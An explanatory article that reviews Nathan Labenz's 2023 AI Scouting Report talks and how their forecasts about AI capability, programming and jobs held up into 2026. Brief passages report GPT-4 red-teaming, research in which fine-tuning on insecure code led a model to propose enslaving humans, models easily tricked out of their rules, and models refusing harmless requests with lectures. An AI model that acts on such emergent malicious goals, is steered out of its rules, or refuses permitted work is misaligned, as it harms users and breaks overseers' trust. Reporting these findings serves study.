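# Nathan Labenz's AI Scouting Report of 2023: what it said about AI, what it expected next, and how that has held up

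## What is the AI Scouting Report, and what did it say AI could do in 2023?

The AI Scouting Report is a slide talk about artificial intelligence that Nathan Labenz, an entrepreneur and podcast host, released on YouTube in three parts in the summer of 2023. OpenAI had launched the chatbot ChatGPT the previous November and GPT-4, then its strongest model, in March. Labenz wanted to explain to newcomers how such models work, what they could already do and what was likely to follow soon. He uses "scouting report" to mean a survey of the field that he repeats as the field changes. Later editions include a 2024 talk to retail investors and a March 2026 edition for a law and AI course at UC Law San Francisco.

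Labenz founded Waymark, a company that makes short video adverts for small businesses. He came to language models, the kind of AI that produces text, as a customer. Labenz (2026) recalled in *AMA Part 2* that in late 2021 Waymark was using OpenAI's GPT-3 to write its scripts, which were still "pretty terrible". In September and October 2022 he tested GPT-4 before its release on OpenAI's red team, a group that tried to make the model behave badly. By the summer of 2023 he was hosting The Cognitive Revolution, an interview podcast about AI, with Erik Torenberg, and advising Athena, a company that supplies executive assistants from the Philippines.

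### Format and parts

Labenz (2023) said he would consider Part 1 of *AI Scouting Report* a success if listeners learned the equivalent of a high-school AP (Advanced Placement) course in machine learning. AP courses teach first-year university material in American high schools. He gave himself 90 minutes. Because the talk relies on graphs and diagrams, the podcast feed carried only short audio announcements directing listeners to the video. He presented it first to his wife and then to a group of 200 Athena assistants.

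Labenz originally planned the *AI Scouting Report* (2023) in two parts, but he made three. Part 1, on fundamentals, appeared in the feed of The Cognitive Revolution on 6 July 2023, though Labenz dated its contents to June. Part 2, on trends in implementation, followed on 19 July. When he announced Part 2, Labenz promised Part 3, on impact, fallout and outlook, for later the same week. It was out by 10 August, when he and Torenberg recorded an episode on how the series was holding up.

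The show's website has a full transcript of Part 3, but only the spoken introductions and a list of chapters for Parts 1 and 2. The fullest text of the Part 1 material is therefore The Cognitive Revolution's *AI Scouting Report* (2024), a later and quicker version from the investor talk of 1 June 2024.

Labenz promised at the start to make no "big, long-term predictions", and repeated the promise in Part 3 before turning to markets and jobs. He said he would discuss trends he expected to continue into the near term.

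### Average, expert, genius

In *AI Scouting Report Part 3*, Labenz compared the AI of mid-2023 with average people, experts and geniuses. He said the leading models were "more capable than an average human on most tasks" and were approaching expert level on tasks with a well-defined standard of good work, such as the standard of care in medicine or the known solution to a common programming problem. He said they had not reached genius, by which he meant the breakthrough insight to pick out a hypothesis that isn't obvious but is worth testing because it may well be true.

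In the investor talk, The Cognitive Revolution's *AI Scouting Report*, Labenz made the first claim more concrete by saying that an AI would do a random piece of white-collar computer work better than a typical intern or young employee. He supported the second claim with exam results. GPT-4 scored 86% on MMLU, a large set of undergraduate and graduate exam questions, and he said this was close to what human experts score in their own fields. On questions from the US medical licensing exam, where the pass mark is in the low sixties, Google's Med-PaLM passed in December 2022 and its successor reached 86% three months later.

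Exams are good evidence for the claim about experts and routine work, since exam questions have known answers and much has been written about them. They are weaker evidence for the claim about "most tasks", because much of an ordinary job is keeping track of a project over weeks, which no exam measures.

Part 3 also has a run of examples from outside text:

- A new microscope images tissue during surgery, and an AI model converts the picture into what a laboratory's chemical stain would show. The usual process takes about eight hours, too long for a surgeon who needs to know whether any cancer remains. The new one takes seconds.
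- Another model reconstructs the picture a person is looking at from a scan of blood flow in the brain.
- Google's PaLM-E robot, told to fetch a snack from a drawer, recovers when someone takes the snack away and puts it back, because it looks at the scene afresh about three times a second and picks its next small action.

Labenz called the brain-scan work "legitimate mind reading", which is generous. The system recovered the image a person was looking at, not what they were thinking, and it worked only for the person whose scans it had been trained on.

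### The tale of the cognitive tape

An early chapter of Part 1 is titled "We now have human-level AI (That does not mean human)". The rest of the talk relies on the point in brackets, that a model can match a person's results by quite different means, with a mix of strengths and weaknesses that no person has. So Labenz compared AI and humans on separate dimensions, in a table he named the "tale of the cognitive tape" after the list of measurements that boxing promoters publish before a fight. The version below comes from the 2024 talk.

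| Dimension | Ahead | Labenz's reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Breadth | AI | Training takes in the text of the internet, in every language |
| Depth | Humans | Experts still go deeper in their own field |
| Breakthrough insight | Humans | Humanity's biggest edge |
| Speed | AI | At least ten times faster, if it can do the task at all |
| Cost | AI | Usually 90% cheaper, on the same condition |
| Availability | AI | Works at any hour, in as many parallel copies as the user wants |
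| Memory | Humans | Human memory gives a coherent sense of self and purpose; AI memory is limited and brittle |
| Spread of advances | AI | An improvement can often move quickly from one model to others, while people are slow to learn |
| Bedside manner | AI | AI beats humans in evaluations |
| Resistance to tricks | Humans | Users can easily confuse a model or talk it out of its rules |

Most of these rows were already there in 2023. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the AI blog *Don't Worry About the Vase*, went through them with Labenz in *OpenAI, Anthropic, and Meta*, a 2 August episode of The Cognitive Revolution. Labenz had graded each side out of three. Mowshowitz accepted most of the grades but cut AI's mark for depth from two to one. He thought "ten times faster" was far too low for taking in information, and put AI's advantage there at thousands of times or more. He noted that AI companies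 were absorbing large losses to win customers, but he still thought AI was much cheaper wherever it was useful at all. He thought AI's bedside manner was excellent when developers had trained the model for the conversation at hand, and terrible when the model refused a harmless request and added a lecture.

Mowshowitz also said the table left out how a system copes with situations unlike anything in its training. A programmer friend of his, who writes code that nobody has written before, had found GPT-4 basically useless for that work. He saw vulnerability to deliberate attack as a separate weakness, but thought the comparison with humans was unfair to AI because an attacker can reset a model after every failed attempt and try again without limit. Mowshowitz said he could get any secret out of Labenz too if he had endless fresh copies of him to question. Labenz said he would add two rows,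 and the 2024 table includes resistance to tricks. Labenz discussed the feedback again on 10 August in The Cognitive Revolution's *Advancements in AI*, where he also raised the point that human performance varies much more than AI performance.

Labenz and Mowshowitz disagreed more seriously about the phrase "human level". Jan Leike, then head of alignment at OpenAI, had put GPT-4 at about the level of a well-read undergraduate. Mowshowitz put it well below an ordinary person, although he said it would beat that person on a list of everyday questions because it had absorbed so much. A student given time to work on one hard problem could begin to make progress, he said, and GPT-4 could not. Labenz suggested that Leike was judging average performance and Mowshowitz peak performance, though Mowshowitz preferred to call it potential. Labenz guessed that Leike and Mowshowitz would still make largely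 the same predictions about what GPT-4 could do on a given day, and Mowshowitz said he would trust Leike's. If so, Labenz's first claim holds, as long as "most tasks" means the short, familiar ones that fill much of an office day.

### How the models learn

Labenz named data, compute and algorithms as the three inputs to any modern AI system. Part 1 has a long chapter on them, and the 2024 talk covers the same three.

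A neural network is a long chain of arithmetic whose behaviour depends on adjustable numbers called parameters. GPT-3 has 175 billion of them, and they start out random. Older systems learned from small datasets that people had labelled by hand, such as images of handwritten digits with the correct digit attached. Labels are scarce, and according to Labenz, the big change came when researchers found tasks for which the raw data already contains the answers.

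For text the task is to predict the next token, a token being a word or a piece of one. The model reads a passage and gives a probability to each of the 50,000 to 100,000 tokens in its vocabulary. The passage itself then shows which token came next. A formula, the loss function, turns the prediction into a penalty, normally the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct token:

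loss = −ln p(correct token)

If a model gives the right word a probability of 0.25, its loss is about 1.39. At 0.5 the loss falls to 0.69, and at certainty it is zero. Training software then works backward through the model, using the chain rule of calculus to find whether a small increase or decrease in each parameter would lower the loss. This calculation is called backpropagation. The software makes all those small changes and goes on to the next batch of text, and the whole loop is called gradient descent.

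Compute matters because each step involves every parameter. Graphics processors can do these calculations in parallel, which is why AI developers buy so many of them. The algorithm is the transformer, a network design made of repeated layers. Each layer has an attention mechanism, which lets the model use information from other tokens in the passage when it processes a given token. A more conventional block of artificial neurons follows.

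Labenz described signs that learning to predict can teach a model other things as well. OpenAI trained a small model only to predict the next character in Amazon reviews. Researchers found a single neuron in it that tracked whether a review was positive or negative, and that neuron alone was the best sentiment classifier then available. Another model was trained only on lists of moves from the board game Othello. Researchers could read the state of a two-dimensional board from the model's internal numbers, and saw the board change with each move.

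### Predictable loss, unpredictable abilities

Developers can forecast a large model's average loss quite well. They train many small models with different amounts of compute, find the best balance between model size and quantity of text for each amount, and extrapolate the results to larger models. Labenz called these patterns scaling laws, but added that "scaling trends" would be a better name, since nothing guarantees that they hold.

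It is hard to tell from a model's loss how good the model will be at a particular skill, because the loss is an average over an enormous number of predictions, and most of them have nothing to do with, say, judging a bet. A model could go from hopeless to perfect at judging bets and the average would barely move. Labenz thought the most important sentence in OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 was "Certain capabilities remain hard to predict", which is also the title of the last chapter of Part 1.

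His example was a test named hindsight neglect, in which a model reads about a gamble, its odds and its outcome, then judges whether the person was right to take it. A 90% chance of winning $100 against a 10% chance of losing $10 is worth $89 on average, so it is a good bet even for someone who then loses the $10. Over several generations, larger models did worse on this test than smaller ones. Extending that trend would have meant forecasting that GPT-4 would do worse still, but it got the test completely right.

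### Grokking

Labenz explained such jumps with what researchers call grokking, which they had observed in very small networks. A network that groks first memorises the training examples and only later learns the general rule. The standard example is modular addition, or addition on a clock face. On a 12-hour clock, 7 + 8 gives 3, because 15 is one full turn plus 3.

In the experiment Labenz described, researchers showed a network some of the possible sums with their answers and held back the rest as a test. Within hundreds of training steps, the network had memorised the training sums but failed on the others. For years researchers had stopped training at that point, because further training on the same data usually makes results on unseen examples worse. This time someone let the training continue, and the network began to get the unseen sums right as well as it approached a million steps.

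Neel Nanda and colleagues then worked out what such a network had learned, in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023). It turns numbers into rotations. On the 12-hour clock each hour is 30 degrees, so 7 becomes 210 degrees and 8 becomes 240. Together they make 450 degrees, which is one full turn and 90 degrees more, and 90 degrees is 3 o'clock. The network holds each angle as a sine and a cosine and combines two angles with the identities that students learn in trigonometry:

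cos(a + b) = cos a cos b − sin a sin b

sin(a + b) = sin a cos b + cos a sin b

For 210 and 240 degrees these give 0 and 1, the cosine and sine of 90 degrees. Nanda's network used a 113-hour clock and several speeds of rotation at once, but the principle is the same. Labenz thought listeners should be a little scared that training produces such alien solutions. The rotation is fairly familiar, since a clock hand does the same thing, but nobody would add 7 and 8 by multiplying sines and cosines. This is the talk's clearest example of a process that is not human-like producing a human-level result.

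Labenz used the word "grokking" more loosely for GPT-4. In Part 3 he cited *Sparks of AGI*, a study by Microsoft researchers with early access to the model. They got it to write graphics code that drew a unicorn, although their version could not take images as input. Labenz thought results like this strongly suggested that "the grokking continues".

That was an inference from behaviour. Researchers can look inside a network trained on modular addition and identify the rule it uses, but the Microsoft team saw only GPT-4's inputs and outputs, as Labenz acknowledged. A good answer can come from a general rule or from a dense mass of remembered associations. The hindsight neglect results don't settle the question either, because they compare different models, which may differ in much besides size, whereas grokking happens to one network over a long training run on fixed data. In the recap that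 opens Part 2 of the *AI Scouting Report* (which the transcript attributes to Torenberg, apparently by mistake), Labenz conceded that in many cases nobody could tell which of the two produced GPT-4's answers.

He had better evidence later. In The Cognitive Revolution's *Understanding AI "Understanding" with Robert Wright of Nonzero Newsletter & Podcast*, he described work by the AI company Anthropic on its model Claude. A transformer passes a list of perhaps 4,000 to 16,000 numbers between its layers. That is far fewer than the concepts it deals with, so each number helps represent many concepts. Anthropic's researchers separated this mixture into more than ten million "features". When they artificially turned up the feature for the Golden Gate Bridge, Claude brought the bridge into every conversation. Asked how to spend $10, it recommended driving across the bridge and paying the toll.

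This answers part of the objection. When the researchers changed an internal representation, the model's behaviour changed too, which shows that the representation helped cause the behaviour. Questioning the model from outside could not have shown this. But a model can have a concept without having a correct general method for using it, so the Golden Gate experiment does not show that GPT-4 had grokked any particular subject in the way the small network had grokked clock arithmetic.

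### The dentistry test

The example that impressed Labenz most came from his own red-team work. When he was a teenager, a dentist stuck a lump of white material behind one crooked tooth, on the theory that his tongue would slowly push the tooth forward. Eventually he wanted it off, and another dentist told him what to do. Years later he described the situation to GPT-4, hinting only that it was unusual. Its answer gave a few possible explanations, with the caveat that none sounded conventional or based on evidence. It also mentioned a material that dentists harden with a light, a detail Labenz had forgotten until he read it and remembered the blue lamp. The advice on removal was basically the same as the second dentist's.

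Labenz was fairly sure that nobody had ever asked quite that question, and took the answer as another sign of grokking. The question may have been new, but light-hardened dental resin is an everyday material with a large literature, so a model could have produced much of the answer by recombining familiar text. The story is more useful as an illustration of Labenz's advice to test AI on things you know well. He could judge the answer because he knew what the dentist had done and how it ended. If he had invented a heart condition, he couldn't have told a good answer from a plausible one. He also recommended looking for very uncommon cases that the tester understands well, because they are less likely to be in a model's training data.

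### Part 2's toolkit, and what became of it

Part 2 was about getting useful work out of models despite their weaknesses. Its chapter list covers the main techniques of the day. Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on a modest set of examples. Chain-of-thought prompting asks the model to write out its reasoning before it answers. Retrieval addresses the problem of invented facts by adding relevant passages to the prompt. To find them, software converts the documents and the question into lists of numbers and picks the passages whose numbers are closest to the question's. Tool use lets a model call other programs, such as a search engine. An agent runs a model in a loop, where it repeatedly checks the situation and takes a step towards a goal.

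Most of this had become standard by 2026, though users often no longer notice it. Developers now train models to reason at length before answering, so few people need to ask for a chain of thought. The leading products have search and other tools built in. They also still use retrieval, along with models that can take in whole documents at once. Agents, which Part 2 covers in a chapter of about four minutes, are now a normal way to use the strongest models, especially for programming.

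Fine-tuning has become less common, at least among people who build applications on other companies' models. Waymark had to fine-tune GPT-3 in 2021 because the model could not pick up the structure of Waymark's scripts from the few examples that fitted into a prompt. In January 2026 Labenz told listeners that fine-tuning was "only rarely necessary". Better instructions and more examples are usually enough, and they leave a developer free to switch to a newer model. Developers also cannot fine-tune the very best models.

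Labenz was also cautious because of newer research by the AI safety researcher Owain Evans and his team, to which Labenz made a small contribution. The team fine-tuned a model to write insecure code, and it then produced malicious responses on subjects unrelated to programming, including a proposal that AI should enslave humans. The effect did not appear when the training examples included an explanation that the insecure code was for teaching. Labenz still thinks fine-tuning can be useful in narrow applications where the developer controls everything that goes into the model.

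## Would AI stop at expert level or pass the best human minds?

By the time of the 2023 talk, models had overtaken the average person and were closing in on experts. Labenz left open whether progress would flatten out somewhere below Einstein's level or continue past it. He called both outcomes "very live" and expected an answer within "2 to 3 years tops". He recorded Part 3 in about mid-July 2023, the week Elon Musk's new company xAI introduced its team, so his deadline fell in July 2026.

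### The arguments in 2023

The main argument for a ceiling was that a language model learns by imitating text people wrote, and very little of that text comes from geniuses. Labenz thought it was a reasonable theory that a model couldn't become smarter than the smartest text it learns from. Developers also couldn't simply have models write more text, because early research suggested that a model trained on its own output deteriorates after a few generations.

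Labenz gave two reasons to doubt that AI would stop at expert level. First, a model is trained on text from every field, while a person masters one or two, so it might find connections that people miss. He had no example of this in 2023. Second, a plateau would require that nobody invent a better method, and he wouldn't bet on that. Only weeks earlier, researchers at Meta had published Megabyte, a variant of the transformer that works on raw bytes.

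Labenz had also heard leading figures in AI estimate how many conceptual advances still separated AI from artificial general intelligence (AGI). He used OpenAI's definition of AGI, a system better than humans at practically all economically valuable work. The estimates usually ranged from zero to three or four, with zero meaning that more chips and data would be enough to reach AGI. Labenz himself thought the number could be zero, one or two.

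### The Metaculus forecasts

Labenz also showed two questions from Metaculus, a site that combines its users' forecasts. The median date for "weak AGI" was less than three years away, and the median for "strong AGI" was 2032. The Decoder's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026*, published in the months after GPT-4's launch, gives similar dates, January 2026 and October 2031. Labenz said 2,800 people had made predictions, but 2,800 was probably the number of predictions, since Metaculus' *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020) listed only 1,663 forecasters two years later.

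His summary of the criteria was also a little off. For weak AGI, a single system has to do four things:

- do well on the maths section of the SAT, the American college entrance exam, working from images of the pages;
- work out what the pronouns refer to in deliberately ambiguous sentences;
- explore all 24 rooms of the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge*;
- pass a Turing test, in which judges chat with a person and a machine and try to tell which is which.

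Labenz said that GPT-4 met three of the four criteria, leaving out the Turing test. But forecasters on a separate Metaculus question, *Will the "silver" Turing Test be passed by 2026?*, put the chance at only 60%. Blockchain.News' *Metacalculus Bet Update* (2026) reports a later tally by Ethan Mollick, a business professor who writes about AI. Mollick credited GPT-4.5, a 2025 model, with passing the Turing test, which leaves GPT-4 with two criteria at most.

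Labenz described strong AGI as the same list made harder, but only the Turing test fits that description. It becomes a two-hour adversarial test with images and audio. Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised*, a copy of the question on a prediction market, lists the other requirements. The system must direct a robot to assemble a model Ferrari from written instructions and solve 90% of a set of interview-level programming problems on the first attempt. It must also average 90% on MMLU, where GPT-4 scored 86%, with at least 75% in every subject.

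In the second half of 2026, neither question had resolved, and Metaculus showed medians of 3 September 2027 for weak AGI and 8 November 2030 for strong AGI. Forecasters had pushed the easier milestone back by more than a year and brought the harder one forward. The easier one probably slipped because, by Mollick's count, the Atari game was the only requirement left to meet, and AI companies have little to gain from meeting it. A model could prove a famous theorem and still not count as weak AGI, so these dates are a poor guide to whether AI has passed the best human minds.

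### From none to "precious few"

In 2023, Labenz summed up AI's limits as "no eureka moments". By June 2024, in the investor edition from The Cognitive Revolution, he had changed this to "precious few". He still thought general-purpose models could not, as a rule, do new science.

The exception that changed his mind was a simulated robot hand learning to twirl a pencil. A robot learns such a trick by trial and error, and an engineer has to write a reward function, a formula that scores each attempt. GPT-4 wrote better reward functions than human specialists did. Labenz's other example was a model trained on 300 billion letters of DNA from bacteria and the viruses that infect them. It could propose new gene-editing complexes and estimate which genes a cell needs to survive.

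The DNA model provides little evidence about general-purpose AI, because it was built for one kind of data. The pencil result is more informative. Anyone can test a reward function by running it and watching whether the hand learns, and AI's later breakthroughs also came mostly where such a test existed.

### Learning from right answers

The training-data argument became much weaker over the next year. In September 2024, OpenAI released o1, a model trained to reason at length before answering. A few months later, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model called R1 and published its training method.

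DeepSeek started with a model that had already learned from ordinary text, then gave it maths and programming problems with answers that a computer could check. The model made many attempts at each problem. Software marked every attempt right or wrong, then adjusted the model to make the successful ones more likely and the failures less likely. In simplified form, the weight of each attempt in that adjustment is

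weight = reward for this attempt − average reward for all attempts at the problem

Suppose a right answer scores 1, a wrong one scores 0, and the model gets 4 out of 16 attempts right. Subtracting the average score of 0.25 gives each right attempt a weight of +0.75 and each wrong one −0.25. The calculation doesn't compare the model's reasoning with a human's, so the model can discover a method that appears nowhere in its training text, and the software will reinforce it if it works.

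R1's reasoning grew longer as training went on, although nobody had asked for that. In one well-known case, it stopped halfway through a maths problem, wrote "that's an aha moment" and tried another approach. In The Cognitive Revolution's *Historic AI Developments & the Emerging Shape of Superintelligence*, Labenz compared the change to the board game Go, where programs that learn from human games stop improving at around human level, but programs that played each other, with winning as the only reward, went far beyond it.

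The method works only if the model can already succeed now and then, because if all 16 attempts fail, every weight is zero and the model learns nothing. Labenz thought that pre-training largely determines which concepts a model has to work with, and that GPT-2 could not have solved some problems however long it was allowed to think. The method also needs a reliable way to check answers. The quality of human text therefore still matters, but it no longer sets a firm limit on how well a model can do in subjects where a computer can check the answers.

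This was arguably one of the missing advances on Labenz's list, and a fairly simple one. R1 used the same basic architecture as earlier language models and still produced text one token at a time.

In that early 2025 conversation, Labenz said AI would "almost undoubtedly" become superhuman at maths and coding, probably in 2025 and certainly by 2026. He was a guest on Sarah Hastings-Woodhouse's podcast *Consistently Candid*, though the transcript labels him "Host" in places. OpenAI had just reported that its o3 model had climbed from about 200th to 50th in the world at competitive programming within two months. Labenz saw no reason for it to stop at first place, as long as people could keep finding harder problems with checkable answers. He was much less sure about subjects that lack such problems.

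He also expected reasoning models to work with specialist models that learn from simulations. Orbital Materials, for example, trains its AI on simulations that calculate the forces on every atom in steps of about a millionth of a billionth of a second. Labenz said the trained model was as accurate as the simulations and ran orders of magnitude faster. Training on simulations is another way around the shortage of human text, though it requires a good simulation. In March 2026 he still thought superintelligence would probably come from combining such abilities in one system, and said nobody had yet done this for biomedicine.

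### Before the deadline

In July 2025, two years after the talk, AI reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for school students. Google DeepMind's Gemini Deep Think scored 35 out of 42, according to AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026). OpenAI also reported a gold-level score. Labenz recalled that shortly beforehand a betting market had put the chance of any AI doing this at about 40%. The result was a surprise, but the setters had already solved the problems, and the best teenagers can solve them. It showed that AI had reached expert level in maths, but not that it could make new discoveries.

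By March 2026 Labenz had enough examples of AI eureka moments to fill a section of the law-school edition from The Cognitive Revolution. Early that year, AI systems were solving an open problem left by the mathematician Paul Erdős about every few days. GPT-5.2 had derived a new result in theoretical physics about gluons, the particles that hold quarks together. A Google model had suggested a new approach to cancer immunotherapy, and a team of AI agents, with some human input, had designed small antibody-like molecules against new variants of the COVID virus.

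These were real discoveries, but probably not the kind Labenz had in mind when he asked about Einstein. Erdős left hundreds of problems, and some had received little attention. Labenz joked that he could hardly judge the physics result because he didn't know what a gluon was.

A much stronger case came in May 2026, about two months before the deadline. Erdős had asked how many pairs among *n* points on a flat surface can be exactly one unit apart. He conjectured that the maximum grows only slightly faster than *n* and is eventually overtaken by *n*^1.01, or any other fixed power above 1. An OpenAI model disproved this by finding arrangements in which the number of pairs grows roughly as fast as *n*^1.014. OpenAI said the model was general-purpose, not trained specifically for mathematics or aimed at this problem, and that outside mathematicians had checked the proof.

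The Intrinsic Perspective's *But Dumbo could already fly?* quotes the mathematician Timothy Gowers, who wrote that "no previous AI-generated proof has come close" to the standard of this one. Another mathematician, Daniel Litt, called it the only interesting result AI had produced autonomously so far. If Litt was right, the Erdős solutions in Labenz's March talk were minor.

The proof also supports Labenz's 2023 guess about combining fields. According to PixelMind AI, the proof used advanced tools from algebraic number theory that mathematicians rarely connect with this kind of geometry. The classical approach to the problem already used a simpler piece of number theory, but the model took the connection much further than people had.

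### After the deadline

The most famous results came just too late for Labenz. By early August, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* had added ten results on long-standing open problems, in fields from coding theory to quantum complexity. In September OpenAI solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow and is one of seven problems with a million-dollar prize. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reported that the company used about 10,000 agents and spent millions of dollars. Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University who was working on closely related questions, publicly asked whether OpenAI had followed a direction it learned about from his team's work, which would mean that some of the insight was human.

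The Riemann hypothesis fell on 20 November 2026. It concerns the zeta function, which for *s* greater than 1 is the infinite sum

ζ(*s*) = 1 + 1/2^*s* + 1/3^*s* + 1/4^*s* + …

Mathematicians extend this function to complex numbers, and the points where it equals zero carry detailed information about how the primes are spread out. In 1859, Bernhard Riemann proposed that all of these points, apart from a well-understood series, have a real part of 1/2. In *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths*, Yates (2026) quotes Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announcing that he had found a proof "working with Claude".

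Alpöge published the proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every logical step. The proof is 17 million lines long, probably more Lean code than people had ever written, according to Williams (2026) in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*. Independent mathematicians ran it through several checkers the next day, and Slashdot's *The New 'Riemann Hypothesis' Proof Has Been Confirmed in Mathlib/Lean Communities* (2026) quotes their statement of "full confidence" in it.

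The theory that AI would level off at expert level had failed in mathematics by May 2026, inside Labenz's window. Whether AI had passed the best human minds was still debatable in July. By late November it was hard to deny that it had done so in the narrower task of proving theorems, since the best mathematicians had tried and failed to prove the Riemann hypothesis for more than 160 years. Alpöge, an expert, described a joint effort, so that proof alone doesn't show what Claude could have done without him. Labenz's deadline was about four months too early on the strictest reading, and his 2025 forecast for maths was right about 2026 but too optimistic about 2025.

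### What people still do better

People had already posed all of these mathematical problems, and the answers could be checked. Einstein, by contrast, is famous partly for asking questions that nobody else was asking. Anthropic (2026) argued in February that evaluations of AI would have to move from solving problems to working out which problems are worth solving. In March, Terence Tao, a leading mathematician, discussed the subject with OpenAI's research chief, Mark Chen. OpenAI's summary says that AI is especially useful where results can be checked reliably, and that frontier research still depends on human judgment and creativity. The later proofs weaken the claim about creativity, but they are much weaker evidence that AI can choose which problems are worth solving.

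People may also learn little from a correct proof. Yuen, in *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, complained that the proof of one of the ten August results dwelt on routine material and then presented its crucial step as if it were obvious. He said the Lean version gave him no understanding. Days after the Riemann proof, Radar Digital's *Riemann hypothesis proof with Claude is certified in Lean* (2026) reported that the proof still lacked a complete explanation for human readers.

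Some of the apparent novelty may also be borrowed. *On OpenAI's sloppiness in citations* points to passages in an OpenAI proof that closely resemble an uncited paper from a decade earlier, which the critic says was surely in the training data. The complaint is fair as a matter of credit but weaker as an argument against machine insight, because human mathematicians also build on older papers, and someone still has to see how to apply an old technique to an open problem.

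AI's abilities are more uneven outside mathematics. In late 2024, in the Future of Life Institute's *Nathan Labenz on the State of AI and Progress since GPT-4*, Labenz described a "jagged" frontier in which models were superhuman at translation but still poor at some simple spatial reasoning. In 2026 he said the latest models roughly matched professionals on a set of legal tasks, if ties counted in the models' favour. A lawyer he cited found them good with documents and legal theory but not with relationships or long negotiations. Labenz also said that hallucinations, or invented facts, were "not really a problem anymore", based partly on the same lawyer's finding that they were less common than mistakes by competent junior colleagues. That finding is useful for legal work, but it doesn't show how a model behaves on a question it cannot answer.

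All this fits Labenz's 2024 guess that AI would become "superhuman in some ways" but remain weird and weak in others. AI's abilities have followed many curves rather than the single one he assumed in his either-or question of 2023.

His comparison table needs several changes as a result. In March 2026 he showed a new version, with a middle band for abilities where AI and humans were about equal, but he did not read out the rows. Breakthrough insight is no longer a human advantage in mathematics, and AI is now close to human experts in depth in several professions. During his son's cancer treatment, Labenz found that the best models kept pace with the senior doctors day after day.

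AI's memory has improved, though humans still win this row. The original GPT-4 could take in about 16 pages at once, and by late 2024 Google's Gemini could handle two million tokens, or several thousand pages. Agents can now summarise their earlier work and carry on. But a longer prompt only partly replaces the sense of self and purpose that gave humans the advantage. AI's resistance to tricks has hardly changed. The chief scientist of the UK's AI Security Institute told Labenz that its testers had never failed to get a model to break its rules.

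## What did it expect for programming, jobs, AI companies and driverless cars?

### Programming

Labenz expected AI to disrupt software development sooner and faster than most industries. His main reason was that a computer can check the work. If a model writes five programs, an automatic test can find one that works, whereas someone would have to read five essays to pick the best.

His evidence came from LeetCode, a website of programming puzzles. With one attempt at each easy problem, GPT-4 solved 68% and human users solved 72%. With five attempts, it beat them comfortably. It beat them on medium problems with one attempt, and its success rate on hard problems with five attempts was twice theirs.

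These figures come from the Microsoft study *Sparks of AGI*, and the last is less impressive than it sounds. The test had only 28 hard problems. GPT-4 solved three of them at the first attempt and four within five attempts, which was twice the human success rate of 7% but left 24 problems unsolved.

LeetCode puzzles are also short and self-contained. Labenz limited his claim of human-level coding to "bite-sized tasks" and said people still had to design whole systems. He thought AI might write most code in the not too distant future. He also reported that Replit, which makes an online programming tool, planned to have an artificial developer working by the end of 2023. Replit missed that date, but in September 2024 it released Replit Agent, which builds an application from a written description.

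Models soon got better at realistic programming work. SWE-bench tests whether a model can fix problems that users have reported in real software projects. In late 2024 Labenz told the Future of Life Institute that the best model could fix about half of them, up from less than 10% at the start of the year. By then, about 16 months after the talk, he was also using AI to help with design, giving OpenAI's o1 the complete code of a small application and asking it to compare several designs for the next feature.

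The forecast about lines of code has come true at the companies that build AI. Anthropic said in an October 2026 securities filing that Claude wrote over 90% of the company's code contributions in September. But much AI code is still not good enough to use. FrontierCode 2.0, a test from the coding company Cognition, grades a model's changes by whether a project's maintainer would accept them. Claude Fable 5.2, Anthropic's strongest public model, scored 49.1% in November.

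All this code has led to a much smaller increase in released software. MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity* describes a study by Demirer, Musolff and Yang, which found that AI agents working alongside a developer raised coding activity by about 140% but software releases by only 20%. This can happen because writing code is only part of the work. Suppose a release takes ten weeks, three for writing code and seven for planning, reviewing and testing. If AI makes the writing 2.4 times as fast, a rise of 140%, and the other work takes as long as before, the release still takes eight and a quarter weeks. The team then ships only 21% more software in a year.

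Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, found a bottleneck in code review. They used records of 300 million work events at 718 firms to compare firms that adopted AI tools at different times. After firms adopted AI agents, reviews took longer, reviewers left more comments, and a larger share of changes needed revision. Labenz was right that automatic tests make programming unusually easy for AI to learn. But a reviewer also has to judge whether the code is clear, fits the rest of the system and is worth having, which a test that only runs the program can't check.

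### Jobs

To show whose work AI would affect, Labenz used a study by researchers at OpenAI and the University of Pennsylvania. Eloundou, Manning and colleagues (2023), in *GPTs are GPTs*, took 1,016 occupations from a US government database, which breaks them down into 19,265 tasks. Human raters and GPT-4 then judged how far a language model could speed up the work. They called a task directly exposed if a chatbot could at least halve the time it takes with no loss of quality. They called it indirectly exposed if this would require extra software built around the model. The main measure gives indirect exposure half weight:

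exposure = share of tasks directly exposed + ½ × share of tasks indirectly exposed

If a job has ten equally important tasks, two of them directly exposed and four indirectly, its exposure is 0.2 + (0.5 × 0.4) = 0.4. By this measure, 80% of American workers were in occupations with at least a tenth of their tasks exposed, and 19% in occupations with more than half.

The study also sorted occupations into five groups by how much preparation they require. The share of workers in occupations more than half exposed was zero in the group that needs the least preparation. It rose to 6%, 11% and 34.5% in the next three groups, then fell to 26% in the top group, where jobs require four or more years of preparation. This ran against the common expectation that machines would replace the least skilled workers first. Language models work with text and code, which many graduates spend their days on,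 but they can't do physical work such as weeding a backyard without a robot.

Labenz thought the drop in exposure at the top fitted his view that AI was approaching expert ability but lacked breakthrough insight. The study offers some support for this, as it found less exposure in jobs that rely heavily on science and critical thinking. But the top group also includes surgeons and others who work with their hands, so the drop may have little to do with breakthrough insight.

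He also said that AI could dramatically speed up half the tasks in half of all jobs. Only the most generous measure in the study by Eloundou and colleagues comes close, at 47% of occupations, and it fully counts tasks that AI could speed up only with extra software. The main measure gives 22%, and the measure for a chatbot without extra software gives 2%. The ratings were also rough. The raters knew language models well but had little experience of most of the occupations, and barbers came out with fairly high exposure. Eloundou and colleagues did not predict when employers would adopt AI, or whether it would help workers or replace them.

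Labenz made no firm forecast for programmers' jobs, but he explained how AI could increase them. Cash machines made bank branches cheaper to run, so banks opened many more and ended up employing more branch staff. In the same way, if GPT-4 made programmers ten times as efficient, software would cost a tenth as much, and companies would go ahead with many projects that had been too expensive.

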